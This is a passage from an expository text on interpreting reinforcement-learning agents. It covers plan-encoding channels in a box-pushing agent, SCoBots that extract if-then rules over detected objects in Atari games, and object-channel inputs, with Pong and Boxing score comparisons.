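The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The box-movement result is better evidence of a plan, since these channels also describe pushes many steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for agent movement to steps where the agent is pushing a box and those channels don't matter. They think the probes did worse because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier study of a similar agent, found that edits along its plan directions succeeded significantly more often than control edits along random directions.

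Knowing the channels also let Taufeeque and colleagues study the weights between them. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and remove it. When two paths compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Deleting the weights that cause this suppression left both paths active, as predicted. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, expecting this to stabilise longer plans. The agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level.

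The detailed analysis covers one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues report that an automatic labelling method, based on how well each channel predicts future moves, found path channels in four other networks, along with the same kinds of weights. This consistency is useful because it concerns what the channels do and doesn't require a channel to have the same index in each run.

The result is probably clean in part because of the network's design. A convolutional layer processes every square in the same way, so each channel forms a map of the board. The network's gates also act on each channel separately, so rotating the channels would change what the network computes. The encoder at the front is purely linear, and its individual channels have no such special role. To interpret it, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its layers and the next layer's weights together to get one filter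 from pixels to gates. A policy for a game without a grid may not have units that are as easy to interpret.

### Policies that act on named objects

Researchers can choose readable features before training instead of searching for them. Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents, or SCoBots, divide a policy into three steps. A detector finds the objects in the frame, fixed formulas calculate relations such as distance and speed, and a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, uses those relations to choose the action.

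Naming the features avoids several problems with beta-VAE codes. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because a person has supplied the factors. If the object positions are correct, the distance between ball and paddle means the same thing in every training run. An object stays in the code however few pixels it covers. The list can also include quantities that suit the decision better than the scene's separate factors. In the earlier ball-and-paddle example, a single rule on the ball's position relative to the paddle reproduces the policy exactly.

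Earlier SCoBots received true object positions from software. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) instead get positions from SPACE, a VAE that learns to detect objects without labels and gives each one separate latents for its presence, location and appearance. Two extra losses use movement between frames to improve the locations and keep each object's appearance code stable. A clustering algorithm sorts the appearance codes into types of object. Reinforcement learning then trains a neural network on relations between the objects, and the program ECLAIRE converts that network into if-then rules that vote on the action.

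For the policies that use objects, the table gives the average score over five episodes in the best of four configurations. The configurations differ in network depth and in whether they use the full list of relations or a shortened one. The scores for the pixel-based network come from earlier work on SCoBots.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Neural network, true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
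| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

When the policy is given the true objects, using readable rules lowers performance slightly in Boxing and somewhat more in Pong. Replacing the true objects with learned detections barely lowers performance in Pong but lowers it substantially in Boxing. Errors in one step carry over into the next, and Grandien and colleagues judge the Boxing detector too inaccurate for competitive play.

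Converting a network into rules can also produce a very different policy. In Pong, the two-layer network with the full list of relations and learned objects scored 16.8, but the rules extracted from it scored −7.6, so they would be a poor explanation of the network. If the rules play the game themselves, however, they describe the policy exactly, and every action depends only on the listed relations because the rules receive no other input. None of the methods that analyze a neural network can guarantee this. A decision may still be hard to follow if many rules contribute to it.

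The names of the features depend on the detector. In Skiing, it classified many trees as the player, so a rule about the player's distance from a flag could actually concern a tree, and someone reading the rules couldn't tell. In Pong, it often missed the ball, so the usual difficulty with small objects returns when a VAE does the detecting. The program fills in zeros for missing objects, so a distance of zero between the ball and the paddle may mean that they are touching or that the detector lost the ball.

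### What a fixed list misses and lets through

A list of concepts can leave out something the policy needs. In Boxing, the one-layer network with true objects scored 97.0 with the full list of relations and 47.4 with the shortened one. In Pong, the shorter list raised the score of the two-layer network's rules from 4.8 to 15.0. It is hard to be sure before training which relations a game requires. A low score may be a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify the omission. If the policy still plays fairly well, the omission may go unnoticed, and the explanation will describe how the policy plays without the missing information.

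Leaving out some features can also be an advantage. Grandien and colleagues restrict the detector to moving objects and exclude the score and the clock, so their policy, unlike one of the Pong imitators described earlier, can't learn to depend on the displayed score.

However, the policy can use everything on the list, including relations that only happen to predict reward. If the opponent's paddle in Pong usually follows the ball, a policy could position its own paddle based on the opponent's, and fail against an opponent that moves differently. This could happen even if every concept were correctly named and the rules were faithful to the policy. The advantage over a pixel policy is that someone reading the rules could see the dependence, delete the opponent's position from the list and train again.

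Object channels are a less restrictive way to supply named features. Each type of object has its own black-and-white image, the same shape as the game frame, showing where those objects are. A standard convolutional policy can use these images without changes to its design and learn which relations matter. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested such policies in Atari games with controlled visual changes. The policies handled these changes much better than policies trained on pixels and remained competitive in the unmodified games.

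This makes the input readable but not the policy, which is still a convolutional network with opaque activations. If the channels leave out the background, the policy should be robust to background changes, so that robustness is little evidence of how it uses the ball. The channels do make this easy to test, since an experimenter can erase the ball from its channel, or move it ten pixels to the left, and record the action. No decoder is involved, and the edit changes only the ball. As with clamped latents, the experimenter would still need to keep the edited positions plausible.

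Blüml and colleagues also gave policies the channels and the original pixels together, which improved robustness and learning speed compared with pixels alone. But this makes explanations based on the channels less reliable, because the policy can again pick up details that nobody named. An experimenter could measure how much it does so by keeping the channels fixed, changing the pixels, and counting how often the action changes.
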